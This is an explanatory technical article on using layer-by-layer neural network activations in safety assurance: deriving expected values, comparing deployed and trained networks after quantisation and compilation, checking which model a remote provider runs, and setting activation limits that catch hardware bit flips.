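# Checking Neuron Activations Layer by Layer in the Safety Assurance of Neural Networks

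## Neurons, activations and what "expected" means in safety assurance

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a camera image, into an answer by passing numbers through many small calculations. Engineers call the intermediate numbers activations. Developers of networks for cars, aircraft and other safety-critical systems record what the activations should be and later compare the actual ones with that record. They do this during development, after installing the network on the hardware that will run it, and while the system is in use. A mismatch can point to a hardware fault, a mistake in the installed software, or an input unlike anything in the training data. Deciding what the activations should be is difficult because a neural network, unlike ordinary safety-critical software, has no written account of what each internal part has to do.

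### How a network computes its answer

A neuron is a calculation that multiplies each of several numbers by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening and colleagues, 2018) writes the weighted sum as u and the activation as v = ReLU(u). ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common activation function that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is "on" for a given input if its activation is above zero, and "off" otherwise.

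Neurons sit in layers, and each layer takes its numbers from the one before. The input layer holds the input itself, the output layer gives the result, and the layers in between are hidden layers. A network small enough to work by hand has two inputs, x1 and x2, one hidden layer of three neurons, and one output:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)
- h3 = ReLU(x2 − 0.5)
- y = 2h1 + h2 − 3h3

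The answer is class A if y is above zero and class B otherwise. For the input (1.0, 0.2), the three sums are 0.8, 0.2 and −0.3. ReLU changes the last to zero, so the hidden layer's activations are (0.8, 0.2, 0). The output y is 1.6 + 0.2 = 1.8, so the answer is class A.

The weights in a real network come from training rather than being picked by hand. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, defines training as the process of optimising a model's weights for a given data set and task. The definition comes from its guidance on machine learning, whose second issue the aviation news site AIN (2024) covered in March 2024. In supervised learning, the kind that matters most here, every training example pairs an input with its correct answer. An algorithm measures the difference between the network's output and that answer, adjusts the weights to reduce it, and repeats this over the whole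 data set many times. The algorithm normally measures only the output, so h1 and h2 have no target values, and the hidden activations end up as whatever made the outputs correct.

### Why the hidden layers have no specification

Engineers can check conventional software step by step because they know what each step is for. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, requires them to trace every requirement to the code and the code back to the requirements. *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning* (Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) explains that each line of embedded code then has a requirement that justifies it. If a requirement calls for a warning below a certain height, a reviewer can find the line that compares height with the limit, confirm that the variable holds height in the right units, and test both branches. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026),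 no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under the standard.

A trained network lacks both complete requirements and code that can be traced to them. Vidot and colleagues, some of them Airbus engineers, use runway detection to illustrate the problem with the requirements. No text or model can list every way a runway may look across weather, light and sensor quirks, so developers collect millions of images in the hope that the data will cover what the written requirements leave out. The resulting network is a long expression of weights and biases, none of which traces to any requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl had already made both points in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), where they looked for neural network equivalents of code and low-level requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026)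 describes a network's source code as, in effect, its training process and weights, neither of which the requirements document specifies.

Testers also cannot rely on reading the intermediate values. Valentin (2022), in *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications*, points out that traditional certification examines a program's possible execution paths. A network instead has many unstructured intermediate values, often millions, none of which is a named variable such as "height". Without such variables, it is generally hard or impossible to verify that the network has captured a known mechanism correctly.

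Zhang and Li (2019) note in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that a network trained only during development has fixed weights afterwards and is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The small network above gives (0.8, 0.2, 0) for the input (1.0, 0.2) every time. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* also treats trained networks as failing the assumption of determinism, which goes too far for most networks in cars and aircraft. Engineers can repeat a measurement of the hidden layer as often as they like, but they lack an independent statement of what it should be.

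### Verification, validation and the safety case

Safety engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a product meets its stated requirements, from validation, which checks whether those requirements were the right ones. NASA's systems engineering handbook phrases these checks as "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" In a systems engineering symposium presentation, Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) apply validation to the finished product as well as to the requirements. They say representative operators should try the product in a representative environment and find that it satisfies the customer's needs.

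Software can meet every written requirement and still cause the loss of a spacecraft. NASA attributes the loss of the Mars Polar Lander in part to software requirements that did not cover premature engine shutoff caused by vibrations during landing. *Safety Issues and Shortcomings With Requirements Definition, Validation, and Verification Processes* (DeSalvo and Fogarty, 2016), a study of aircraft electronics for the US Federal Aviation Administration, names four root causes, including missing or incorrect requirements and, separately, the incorrect implementation of correct ones.

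Both kinds of checking feed into a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 requires one. In Zhang and Li's summary, the argument has to show that the safety requirements are complete and that evidence from development satisfies them. Validation addresses whether the requirements are complete, and verification addresses whether they are satisfied. An activation check can supply only part of the evidence. Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) reviewed practical safety methods for neural networks in *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* and concluded that most target one particular weakness each, so the argument for a complex system will often need several methods.

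The "stated use" also needs a definition, which an operational design domain (ODD) provides by specifying the conditions under which a system is meant to work. EASA's version covers environment, geography and time of day. EASA also asks for the range and distribution of each operating parameter and the dependencies between them. For a runway detector, the parameters might include visibility, sun angle and distance to the threshold. Drawing up such a list is hard, and *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), a study from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because developers otherwise have little guidance.

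An input can also satisfy every parameter on the list and still be unlike the network's training data. EASA uses the word "novelty" for data that the existing parameters place inside the ODD but a fuller description would have placed outside it. Houben and colleagues add that training data cannot realistically be large enough to capture every situation. Activations are attractive because they give engineers a second way to examine an input, which does not require anyone to have thought of the right parameter beforehand.

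### Where the expected values come from

Hidden layers have no specification, so engineers take the expected values from one of three sources, each of which helps them answer a different question: a trusted implementation of the same network, a record of activations on training data, or a meaning they assign to a layer.

Engineers can use a trusted implementation to check whether the installed network computes what the trained network computes. The two are rarely identical. EASA distinguishes the trained model, which exists at the end of training, from the inference model, which developers produce by transforming the trained model for the target platform. Engineers run both on the same inputs and compare them layer by layer. For example, if a conversion error in the small network changes the bias of h2 from −1 to −0.95, the input (1.0, 0.2) gives h2 = 0.25 instead of 0.2, and y = 1.85 instead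 of 1.8. The answer is still class A, so a test of the final answer passes, but a comparison of the hidden layers reveals the error. This comparison is verification in a strict sense, with the trained network used as the requirement. A perfect match therefore shows only that the installed network reproduces the trained one, including any faults.

A record of activations on training data can be used to check whether a new input produces activations like those of the training inputs. This approach depends on a regularity that Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) describe in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*. Inputs of the same class often share an activation pattern, meaning the same neurons are on and the same neurons are off, even when the inputs themselves differ a good deal. *Learning Minimal Neural Specifications* (2024) also reports this for well-trained networks but warns that a significant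 portion of the neurons may play no substantial role. A record that treats every neuron as equally informative may therefore contain a lot of noise.

Reading a specification out of such patterns goes back at least to *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019). *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automates this. The tool runs a network over a data set and stores the activations of a chosen layer, either as values or as on/off states. For each input, it also records whether the output has a desired property, for instance that the network correctly classified the image as a 2. It then trains a decision tree, a sequence of yes/no tests, to predict the property from the activations. Each path through the tree that leads to a single label becomes a rule.

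In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one rule for the digit 2 fitted 917 training images. On new images, the rule was right about 95% of the time when it applied, but it covered only about 18% of the images it was meant to cover, so failing to match it is weak evidence that anything is wrong. Gopinath and colleagues call their rules "likely specifications". The word "likely" matters because the rules, unlike requirements, describe what the network did on the available data rather than what it ought to do, and so include any mistakes it learned from biased or mislabelled examples.

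When a layer has an assigned meaning, the check is whether it represents what the design says it represents. Valentin works with a network that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway from a camera image. Certain internal values are supposed to encode the sideways offset and the heading, and nothing about the time of day or which runway it is. One proposed test fits a simple linear model to each true quantity and requires that only one internal value predicts it. Another requires that none of those values predicts the time of day or which runway it is.

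These expected values are the closest to ordinary requirements, because people write them down before looking at the activations. Their weakness is that a concept found in the activations may have no causal effect on the network's output. Gopinath and colleagues note that methods for finding concepts usually need a separate step, such as an intervention on the network, to establish that there is one.

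### A reference record for the example network

The small network is enough to build a record from training data. Take three training inputs whose correct class is A:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | h3 | Pattern | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 0.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 110 | 1.8 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 110 | 1.3 |
| (0.8, 0.3) | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 110 | 1.1 |

In the pattern, 1 means a neuron is on and 0 means it is off. All three inputs give the pattern 110. A finer record contains each neuron's lowest and highest values, which form a box: [0.5, 0.8] for h1, [0.1, 0.3] for h2 and [0, 0] for h3. The pattern and the box together are the reference record for class A.

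A monitor is a program that makes this comparison while the network is in use. Here it checks two new inputs that the network assigns to class A. The input (0.6, 0.1) gives (0.5, 0, 0). It fails the pattern check because its pattern is 100, and it fails the box check because h2 is below 0.1. The input (0.7, 0.4) gives (0.3, 0.1, 0), which has the right pattern but falls outside the box at h1. Whether this second alarm is useful depends on facts outside the network. If (0.7, 0.4) is a valid example of class A, the alarm is false, and three training inputs were too few to set the box's limits.

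The input (0.95, 0.3) gives (0.65, 0.25, 0). The pattern is 110 and every value lies inside the box, so the monitor raises no alarm. Since y is 1.55, the network assigns the input to class A. Suppose the true class is B. The network might make this error because the two classes differ in something that neither x1 nor x2 measures, or because the training set had no class B examples from this region. Comparing the activations with the record cannot reveal the error, because a genuine class A input would produce the same activations.

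The other sources of expected values also fail to reveal the error. A trusted implementation returns the same (0.65, 0.25, 0). If engineers have assigned h1 the meaning "how far x1 exceeds x2", then 0.65 is correct. A proof can show that every input with the pattern 110 receives the answer A, because h3 is then zero and y equals 2h1 + h2, a sum of two positive numbers. But the proof doesn't establish that A is the true class of those inputs.

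Geng and colleagues measured how often this happens with images of handwritten digits. For each digit, they built a pattern from the neurons that were always on, or always off, across its training images. Of the 980 test images of a zero, 967 matched the pattern for zero, but so did 20 images of other digits. Each digit's pattern had between 8 and 32 such wrong matches. A few may be labelling errors. As an example of imperfect data, Geng and colleagues show one test image labelled 7 that their pattern for 1 contradicts. They also tried a stricter pattern, which added neurons that were in the same state for at least 99% of the training images. It cut the wrong matches for zero from 20 to one, but only 775 of the 980 zeros still matched.

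## Comparing the deployed network with the trained one, layer by layer

Before a trained network runs on its final hardware, engineers export it from the training software to an exchange file, compile it for a particular chip, and quantise it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Each step can change what the network computes, often without an error message. Engineers can find where this has happened by comparing the installed network with the trained one layer by layer.

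### How deployment changes what a network computes

Export can go wrong because training frameworks use the same name for slightly different operations. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) illustrates this with max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window of the input. If the windows do not fit the input exactly, the framework adds padding at the edges. Keras adds it on the right and bottom only, while PyTorch adds it on all four sides. Take a row of three values, 3, 5 and 4, and windows of two. Keras pairs 3 with 5 and 4 with padding, giving (5, 4). PyTorch pairs 3 with padding and 5 with 4, giving (3, 5). Both results have two values, so software that confuses the two conventions still runs.

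Compilers may also change the order of additions to suit the chip. Computers round after every floating-point operation, so (a + b) + c can differ from a + (b + c). The differences are usually tiny, but they can grow. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a large language model produced 80 different outputs over 1,000 runs on the same input, even though it always took the most likely next token (a word or part of a word). On a server, the order of additions depends on how many requests arrive together. A network that runs alone on one chip avoids that source of variation.

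Quantisation changes the numbers more. Qiu, Vavelidou and colleagues (2021), in *ML-EXRAY*, describe the simplest 8-bit scheme, in which a range from min to max is divided into 255 equal steps:

- stored integer: q = round(255 × (v − min) / (max − min))
- recovered value: v′ = min + q × (max − min) / 255

For the input (1.0, 0.2), the example network has h2 = 0.2. With a range of 0 to 0.8, this value lies 63.75 steps above zero. It rounds to 64, and the recovered value is 0.2008. If someone instead enters the range for h2 as 0 to 80, each step is about 0.31 wide, so 0.2 is 0.64 of a step. It rounds to 1, and the recovered value is about 0.31.

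The output y rises from 1.8 to 1.91, and the answer is still class A. The input (0.6, 0.6) also gives h2 = 0.2, but with h1 = 0 and h3 = 0.1, so the correct output is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 and the answer is class B. With h2 misread as 0.31, y becomes about 0.01 and the answer changes to class A.

A range can be bad even without a typing error. Quantisation tools usually set ranges by running sample inputs through the network, and Qiu and colleagues point out that a single outlier can stretch the range so far that ordinary values share only a few quantisation steps.

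New hardware can change a network's answers even when the model file and its quantization ranges stay the same. Shin (2026), in *Is INT8 Portable?*, ran one 8-bit image classifier on several processors. Two processors that used the same integer routines gave the same answer on all 1,000 test images, while pairs with different routines agreed on only 958 to 965. With 32-bit numbers, every pair agreed on all 1,000. An accuracy test would not reveal the 8-bit disagreements because the correct answers gained and lost cancelled out, leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. The disagreements matter in a car that runs the same input on two computers and treats a mismatch as a fault.

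Shin also found that one Qualcomm chip ignored the ranges in the file. The network compiled and ran without an error, but its accuracy fell from 75% to 0.5%. Quantising again with Qualcomm's own tool brought accuracy back to 73.5%.

### The comparison, step by step

The comparison needs a trusted version, usually the trained network in its original framework with 32-bit numbers. Engineers then take five steps:

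1. Fix a set of inputs and give both versions exactly the same ones.
2. Save the output of every layer in both versions.
3. Pair up the layers that should match, allowing for any that the compiler merged or reordered.
4. Compute the difference for each pair.
5. Find the first layer where the difference jumps.

Engineers must choose whether to give both versions the same raw image or the same prepared image, because part of the software prepares each image before it reaches the network. Qiu and colleagues measured how mistakes in this preparation affect the accuracy of image classifiers. Swapping the red and blue channels lowered accuracy by 7 to 19 percentage points, and scaling pixels to the wrong range lowered it by up to 20. A comparison that starts from prepared images misses such mistakes, so engineers also start from the raw image and compare the outputs of the two preparation routines.

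Pairing the layers takes the most care. A compiler often merges a weighted sum with the ReLU that follows it, so the deployed network never stores the sum. In the example network, the input (1.0, 0.2) gives h3 a sum of −0.3, which ReLU turns into zero. Comparing the trained network's sums with the deployed network's activations would therefore show a false error of 0.3 at h3. A merged layer's output corresponds to that of the last original layer it replaces. If the deployed version stores values in a different order, engineers have to reorder one set before comparing the two.

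An error in one layer passes into the layers after it. When h2 is 0.31 instead of 0.2, the output layer appears to be wrong by 0.11 even though it calculates correctly. To distinguish a layer's own errors from those it receives, engineers can feed each deployed layer the reference version's input. The output layer then receives (0.8, 0.2, 0) and returns 1.8, which matches the reference and shows that the error came from an earlier layer. This method isolates faults, but it can miss small errors that look harmless in each layer and add up to a wrong answer. A run that lets errors accumulate shows their combined effect but makes the source harder to find, so it is useful to do both.

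### Three ways to measure a difference

Write r for a layer's reference activations, d for the deployed ones and n for the number of neurons. The common measures are:

- maximum absolute error: max |dᵢ − rᵢ|
- normalised root-mean-square error: √(Σ(dᵢ − rᵢ)² / n) / (max rᵢ − min rᵢ)
- cosine similarity: Σdᵢrᵢ / (√Σdᵢ² × √Σrᵢ²)

The next table applies them to the hidden layer of the example network for the input (1.0, 0.2), where the reference is (0.8, 0.2, 0).

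| Deployed version | Activations | Maximum error | Normalised error | Cosine | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct range | (0.8, 0.2008, 0) | 0.0008 | 0.0006 | 1.000 | 1.80 |
| Mistaken range for h2 | (0.8, 0.31, 0) | 0.11 | 0.082 | 0.992 | 1.91 |
| Every value doubled | (1.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.8 | 0.595 | 1.000 | 3.60 |

Cosine similarity compares only the direction of the two lists of numbers, so the doubling doesn't affect it. For the mistaken range it is 0.992, close to a perfect score of 1. Maximum absolute error reveals both faults but doesn't account for the scale of the layer. An error of 0.11 is serious in a layer whose values only go up to 0.8, but trivial in one whose values reach 100. It also gives the same result whether one neuron is wrong or all of them are.

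Normalised error corrects for scale but averages over the layer. If one neuron out of 10,000 is wrong by the layer's whole range, the normalised error is only 0.01. One very large reference value can also inflate the denominator and hide errors in the rest of the layer. None of the three measures accounts for how strongly the next layer depends on each neuron. In the example network, an error in h3 moves the output three times as far as an equal error in h2.

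### From ML-EXray to current tools

ML-EXray, which Qiu and colleagues built in 2021 for networks on phones, automated most of these steps. A developer adds a few lines of code to an app to record its values. The tool runs the same data through a reference version and compares its accuracy with that of the version on the phone. If the phone version is less accurate, the tool computes the normalised error layer by layer and checks for common mistakes, such as swapped colour channels.

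Its best results came from two image classifiers whose accuracy fell to zero after 8-bit quantisation. When MobileNet v2 worked correctly, its normalised error stayed below 10% in every layer. In the failing version, the error jumped at the second layer, a depthwise convolution (a layer that filters each channel separately). The error disappeared when the phone used TensorFlow Lite's slow reference routines, so the fault lay in the fast routine for that operation. MobileNet v3 failed even with the reference routines. Its error peaked at layers 33, 44, 57 and several later ones, all of which compute averages. Nobody had reported either fault before.

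Routine recording added at most 3 milliseconds per image. Saving every layer's output took from 14 seconds to almost two minutes and produced up to 478 megabytes of data, so it is better suited to a test bench than to a moving car. ML-EXray examined individual layers only after accuracy had dropped, so it needed test data with correct answers and would have missed the disagreements that Shin found.

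Several quantisation tools now include layer comparison. LiteRT, formerly TensorFlow Lite, has a debugger that gives the 32-bit and 8-bit versions of each layer the same input, with an option to let errors accumulate instead. Its guide compares each layer's root-mean-square error with the size of one quantisation step. Rounding alone should give an error of about 0.29 of a step, so a much higher figure suggests another problem, such as values outside the quantisation range. ONNX Runtime, which runs networks in the ONNX format, reports both the error from quantising an activation alone and the total difference in that activation between the two networks. Qualcomm's AIMET saves the layer outputs of the original network and a simulated quantised one under matching names, so that engineers can compare them with the chip's outputs.

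Matching layers between the trained and deployed networks is harder with the software that runs large language models, because it reorganises the network heavily for speed. Gemma 3, a Google model, lost nearly 30% of its accuracy on one benchmark when run in vLLM, a popular program of this kind. Developers spent months on the wrong explanations before they found that vLLM was restricting every layer to the most recent part of the text, when only some layers should have been restricted.

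Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, automate the search for such faults. A language model reads the code of both versions, matches their components and writes short programs to align the outputs. Where the reference has three separate layers and vLLM has one merged layer, for example, the program joins the three outputs into one. Ekka then computes an error ratio for each component:

error ratio = ‖deployed − exact‖ / ‖reference − exact‖

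Here "exact" is the reference version run with 32-bit numbers, "reference" is the same version run at the lower precision used in deployment, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. A ratio near 1 means the deployed component's error is about as large as the error the lower precision would cause in any correct version. Ekka searches for the first component where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays there, since a single spike usually comes from faulty alignment.

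Ekka ranked the faulty component among its top three likely causes in 80% of single attempts on 17 real faults from vLLM and a similar program, SGLang, at about $30 per case. It also diagnosed four open faults, and the developers confirmed all four. Gu and colleagues tested only faults they could reproduce, which excluded many that needed special hardware or very large models. Ekka also needs a correct reference and an error that recurs, so it is less suited to timing faults or hardware corruption such as soft errors.

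### Semantics preservation in aviation

Developers of airborne software normally have to verify its requirements on the final hardware, unless they can justify carrying over results from another environment. Valot, Fabre and colleagues at Airbus Helicopters and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA propose such a justification in *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (2025).

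The comparison starts from the Machine Learning Model Description, which the aviation standard ED-324/ARP6983 places between the design of a network and its implementation. The description lists every operation, connection and weight, and leaves out anything that matters only for training. Programmers can then treat it as a complete specification.

The installed network must also preserve the semantics of the trained one. Valot and colleagues define this as meeting the requirements that the trained network has already met. If the trained network satisfies every accuracy limit on the test data, the installed network must too. The two need not produce identical numbers.

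Descriptions of a network can be divided into four levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, and the third adds the order of operations. The fourth adds how the hardware carries out those operations, and at this level the deployed and trained networks should agree to the last bit. A more detailed description leaves less room for numerical differences but takes more work to reproduce.

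ONNX does not meet the second level because it does not define what happens when a result is too large for its number format. An 8-bit integer can hold values from −128 to 127, so 127 + 1 has no correct answer unless the format specifies one. One chip might return 127 and another −128. The SONNX working group has begun writing a safety-related profile of ONNX that formally defines each operation. Gauffriau and colleagues preferred a different format, NNEF, which specifies the padding on each side and so removes the ambiguity between Keras and PyTorch.

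Valot and colleagues tested their approach on two helicopter networks, one that estimates the aircraft's weight and one that estimates the loads on it. They had to adjust both exported files for the code generators before the networks could run on the aircraft computer. None of the generators supported the main operation in the weight estimator, so the team rebuilt that network by hand in SCADE, a design tool for safety-critical software. Such manual work is a good reason to compare the deployed network with the trained one.

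### Justifying a tolerance

A tolerance is easiest to defend when it follows from a requirement. The weight estimator's mean absolute error had to stay below 0.07, and the trained network achieved 0.053. The installed network's mean error can exceed this by no more than the largest difference between the two networks' outputs. Any difference up to 0.017 therefore keeps the requirement. Valot and colleagues repeated the calculation for each accuracy measure and kept the strictest result, which was 0.008 for the weight estimator and 0.015 for the load estimator. They then measured the largest difference on the test data:

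| Number format | Weight estimator (limit 0.008) | Load estimator (limit 0.015) |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, aircraft-type processor | 0.0000007 | 0.0000007 |
| 16-bit floating point | 0.003 | 0.002 |
| 16-bit integer | 0.0004 | 0.002 |
| 14-bit integer | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| bfloat16 (16-bit, less precise) | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 12-bit integer | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 10-bit integer | 0.03 | 0.1 |

The 32-bit versions on the embedded processor pass, with errors more than 10,000 times smaller than the limit. Valot and colleagues also list the bfloat16 and 14-bit versions of the load estimator as failing, although the reported error of 0.01 is below the limit, and they do not explain why.

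The limit of 0.008 is derived from R², the share of variation in the data that the network explains, and rests on the assumption that rounding errors are unrelated to the network's existing errors. If rounding pushed each estimate further from the truth, the damage would depend on the mean absolute error, 0.053, instead of the much smaller average bias, 0.017. The limit would then be about 0.003, which would put the 16-bit floating-point version on the borderline. All these figures apply only to the test inputs, and Valot and colleagues suggest also limiting the probability of a larger difference on other inputs.

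A hidden layer's tolerance depends on how its errors affect the output. In the example network, if each hidden activation is wrong by at most t, then y changes by at most 2t + t + 3t = 6t. The input (0.6, 0.6) has y = −0.1, so its answer cannot change if t is below about 0.017. 8-bit storage with the correct range causes an error of at most half a step, or 0.0016, which is well below this limit. With the mistaken range, the error in h2 alone can reach 0.16, which exceeds it.

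In a deep network, this worst-case sum tends to grow with every layer until it is far larger than any error seen in practice, so engineers often measure the differences between versions they already accept and set the tolerance just above them. Gu and colleagues support their threshold of 1.5 this way. In correct components, 99% of error ratios were below 1.41, while the ratios in faulty components started at 3.13. Engineers can use such a gap to identify abnormal differences, but to show that smaller differences are safe, they still need to link them to the network's accuracy.

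### When matching outputs is enough

Valot and colleagues compare only outputs, which is reasonable for their purpose because the requirements concern the output. An installed network that stays within the tolerance meets those requirements whatever its hidden layers do. Some internal differences are also harmless. When Qiu and colleagues gave a text classifier the same reviews with and without capital letters, its internal values changed drastically but its accuracy stayed exactly the same.

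Comparing outputs works less well when the output is coarse or there are few test inputs. For example, (1.0, 0.2) stays in class A despite the mistaken range for h2.

In *Intelligence per Iteration*, Kolawole, Busoye and colleagues (2026) found the same problem on real devices. They studied looped models, which run one block of layers repeatedly, and compiled seven of them into 280 versions for phones, circuit boards and servers. All 280 ran without raising an error, but 94 computed wrong answers. The broken phone versions solved none of their puzzles but filled in 32% to 90% of the cells correctly, so their output looked like a working model's failed attempt at a hard puzzle.

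Kolawole and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the hidden activations of looped models after two rounds of the loop with those of a 32-bit reference. They set the threshold for phones at 0.821 using versions whose accuracy they knew, then applied it to 72 others. It flagged all 47 broken versions and none of the 24 correct ones. Measuring agreement between the outputs at the same point missed 39 of the 47. The activation comparison could not identify versions that had lost only some accuracy, because their activations were similar to those of correct versions. Looped models may also be an easy case, since a faulty operation repeats its error in every round.

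Kolawole and colleagues simulated 46 of the broken phone versions on an ordinary computer, and 30 of them worked correctly there. A simulation of the quantised network is therefore a poor substitute for measurements from the device. It is also a poor reference for checking those measurements, because it can contain the same quantisation fault as the device, and the fault would then not show up in the comparison.

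A layer in the deployed network has to match the same layer in the trained network whenever something else depends on it. In the example network, the reference record for class A allows h2 values between 0.1 and 0.3. If the deployed network computes h2 as 0.31 for the training example (1.0, 0.2), a monitor using that record raises an alarm even though the network still classifies the example correctly. Engineers who plan to monitor a layer should either compare it with the trained network's layer or build the record from the deployed network.

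### Checking which model a remote provider runs

A company that uses a language model on someone else's servers cannot inspect the installation. The provider could save money by switching to a smaller model or coarser quantisation, and tests of the approved model would no longer apply. Comparing activations is one way to check for a switch, because a different model produces different activations.

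In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the provider sends its text with a fingerprint, a random projection that compresses the activations into a few numbers. The customer runs the same text through a trusted copy of the model, computes the same projection and compares the two results. The threshold is calibrated on setups the customer accepts, such as different types of graphics processor, so that ordinary rounding differences do not count as cheating. Two output tokens were enough to distinguish a 4-bit version of the model from the approved one almost perfectly.

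A fingerprint shows that the approved model produces these activations when it reads this text, but not that the model wrote the text. A provider could write anything, run it through the approved model afterwards and send a perfect fingerprint. Karvonen and colleagues therefore offer a separate check on the choice of words, which needs about 300 tokens to detect 4-bit quantisation.

Rerunning a large model takes a lot of computation, and several proposals from 2026 check only part of it. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme in which the provider commits to all the model's activations in a form it cannot alter later. The customer picks one output neuron at random and recomputes its value from the reported values of the previous layer. The customer then picks one of the neurons that fed into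 it and repeats the check, layer by layer, back to the input.

Suppose a provider runs the example network with the mistaken range and reports hidden activations of (0.8, 0.31, 0) and y = 1.91. The output passes the check because 2 × 0.8 + 0.31 = 1.91. If the customer next picks h2, the check fails because 1.0 + 0.2 − 1 = 0.2, not the reported 0.31. If the customer picks h1 or h3, it passes. One path therefore catches the error one time in three, and ten independent paths catch it about 98% of the time.

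Anchuri and colleagues report that the provider's part of the check takes milliseconds, compared with minutes for a full cryptographic proof. In their tests on an image classifier and a 7-billion-parameter language model, the check always detected a substitute that behaved very differently. The formal guarantee covers only such substitutes, so the check could miss a slightly coarser quantisation. It also reveals some of the model's internal values, which a provider may want to keep secret.

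*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers. The customer picks a block, recomputes it in protected memory from the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output. *TensorCommitments* (2026) describes a method that attaches a short cryptographic commitment to each layer's activations, so that an auditor can check a few proofs instead of rerunning the model.

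Full cryptographic proofs must also handle rounding. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) accepts small floating-point differences. Its proof shows that the provider holds intermediate values consistent with the promised model, without revealing the weights. *Sable* (2026) aims for exact agreement instead, because one changed token alters everything the model writes after it.

Customers without access to activations can still test the model's text output. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares how often a provider's model gives each one-token answer with how often a trusted deployment does, using at most a few hundred tokens per audit. But a provider that recognises the test questions could pass the audit by sending them to the approved model and everything else to a cheaper one.

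## Activation limits that detect hardware faults

A deployed network that matches the trained one on the test bench can still give a wrong answer later, because hardware errors occasionally occur. Some of these errors produce an activation far larger than any the network normally computes. Engineers can detect such values by recording each layer's lowest and highest activation in advance and checking new activations against those limits.

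### Soft errors and silent data corruption

A soft error is a temporary fault that flips one or more bits without damaging the hardware. Causes include neutrons from cosmic radiation, alpha particles from radioactive isotopes, and electromagnetic leakage between circuits. Many flips have no effect on the result. Others cause a crash or an invalid number, which the system can detect. If a flip leads to a wrong result and nothing reports a fault, engineers call it silent data corruption.

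Defective chips can also corrupt data silently, often only at certain temperatures or loads. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, cite Meta's report that silent corruption interrupted the training of one language model six times in 54 days. Google estimated one event every week or two while training another. Such training runs use thousands of processors, so these events should be far less frequent in a single car computer.

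Error-correcting memory protects against some hardware faults. A common version corrects one flipped bit in a block and detects two, but it does not cover errors in the circuits that do the arithmetic.

### How one flipped bit becomes an enormous activation

The damage depends on which bit flips. Two common number formats, 32-bit floating point and the shorter bfloat16, both use one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that encode a whole number e, and a set of mantissa bits that encode a fraction m between 0 and 1:

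value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

The number 0.5 equals 2^(−1), so e is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the first of these bits gives 11111110, or 254, and the value becomes 2^127, about 1.7 × 10^38. Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026), in *RangeGuard*, use this example to explain why a few flips can ruin a network that tolerates ordinary rounding. Other flips in the same number do much less:

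| Bit flipped in 0.5 | New value |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-lowest exponent bit | 0.125 |
| Highest exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10^38 |

The highest exponent bit is 0 in every number smaller than 2. Flipping it multiplies a number below 1 by 2^128 and turns a number from 1 up to 2 into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), a code for an invalid result. Most weights in a trained network are close to zero, so flipping this bit is dangerous in nearly all of them.

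In the example network, the input (0.6, 0.6) gives hidden activations (0, 0.2, 0.1) and y = −0.1, so the answer is class B. If the highest exponent bit of h2 flips, 0.2 becomes about 6.8 × 10^37. The output y becomes just as large, and the answer changes to class A.

In a deep network, every neuron that uses the corrupted value produces a huge sum, and ReLU passes positive sums on unchanged. An error in a weight spreads faster than an error in an activation, because a convolutional network (the usual type for images) applies each weight at many positions in the image.

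Errors have further routes through transformers, the networks behind large language models. Attention layers mix information between tokens, so one corrupted token can affect others. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, carry the error past later layers. The model also uses each token it generates as input when producing the next one. A single wrong token can therefore change the rest of the answer, as Huang, Di and Li (2026) point out in *Not All Errors Are Equal*.

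### Recording the limits and repairing values

Engineers run fault-free data through the network and record the lowest activation, T_low, and the highest, T_up, at each chosen layer. They then insert a protection layer, usually after the activation function, which compares every value with the two limits. The network needs no retraining. Two simple repairs are common:

- Ranger caps the value at the limit: r(x) = T_up if x > T_up; T_low if x < T_low; otherwise x.
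- Clipping sets it to zero: r(x) = 0 if x > T_up or x < T_low; otherwise x.

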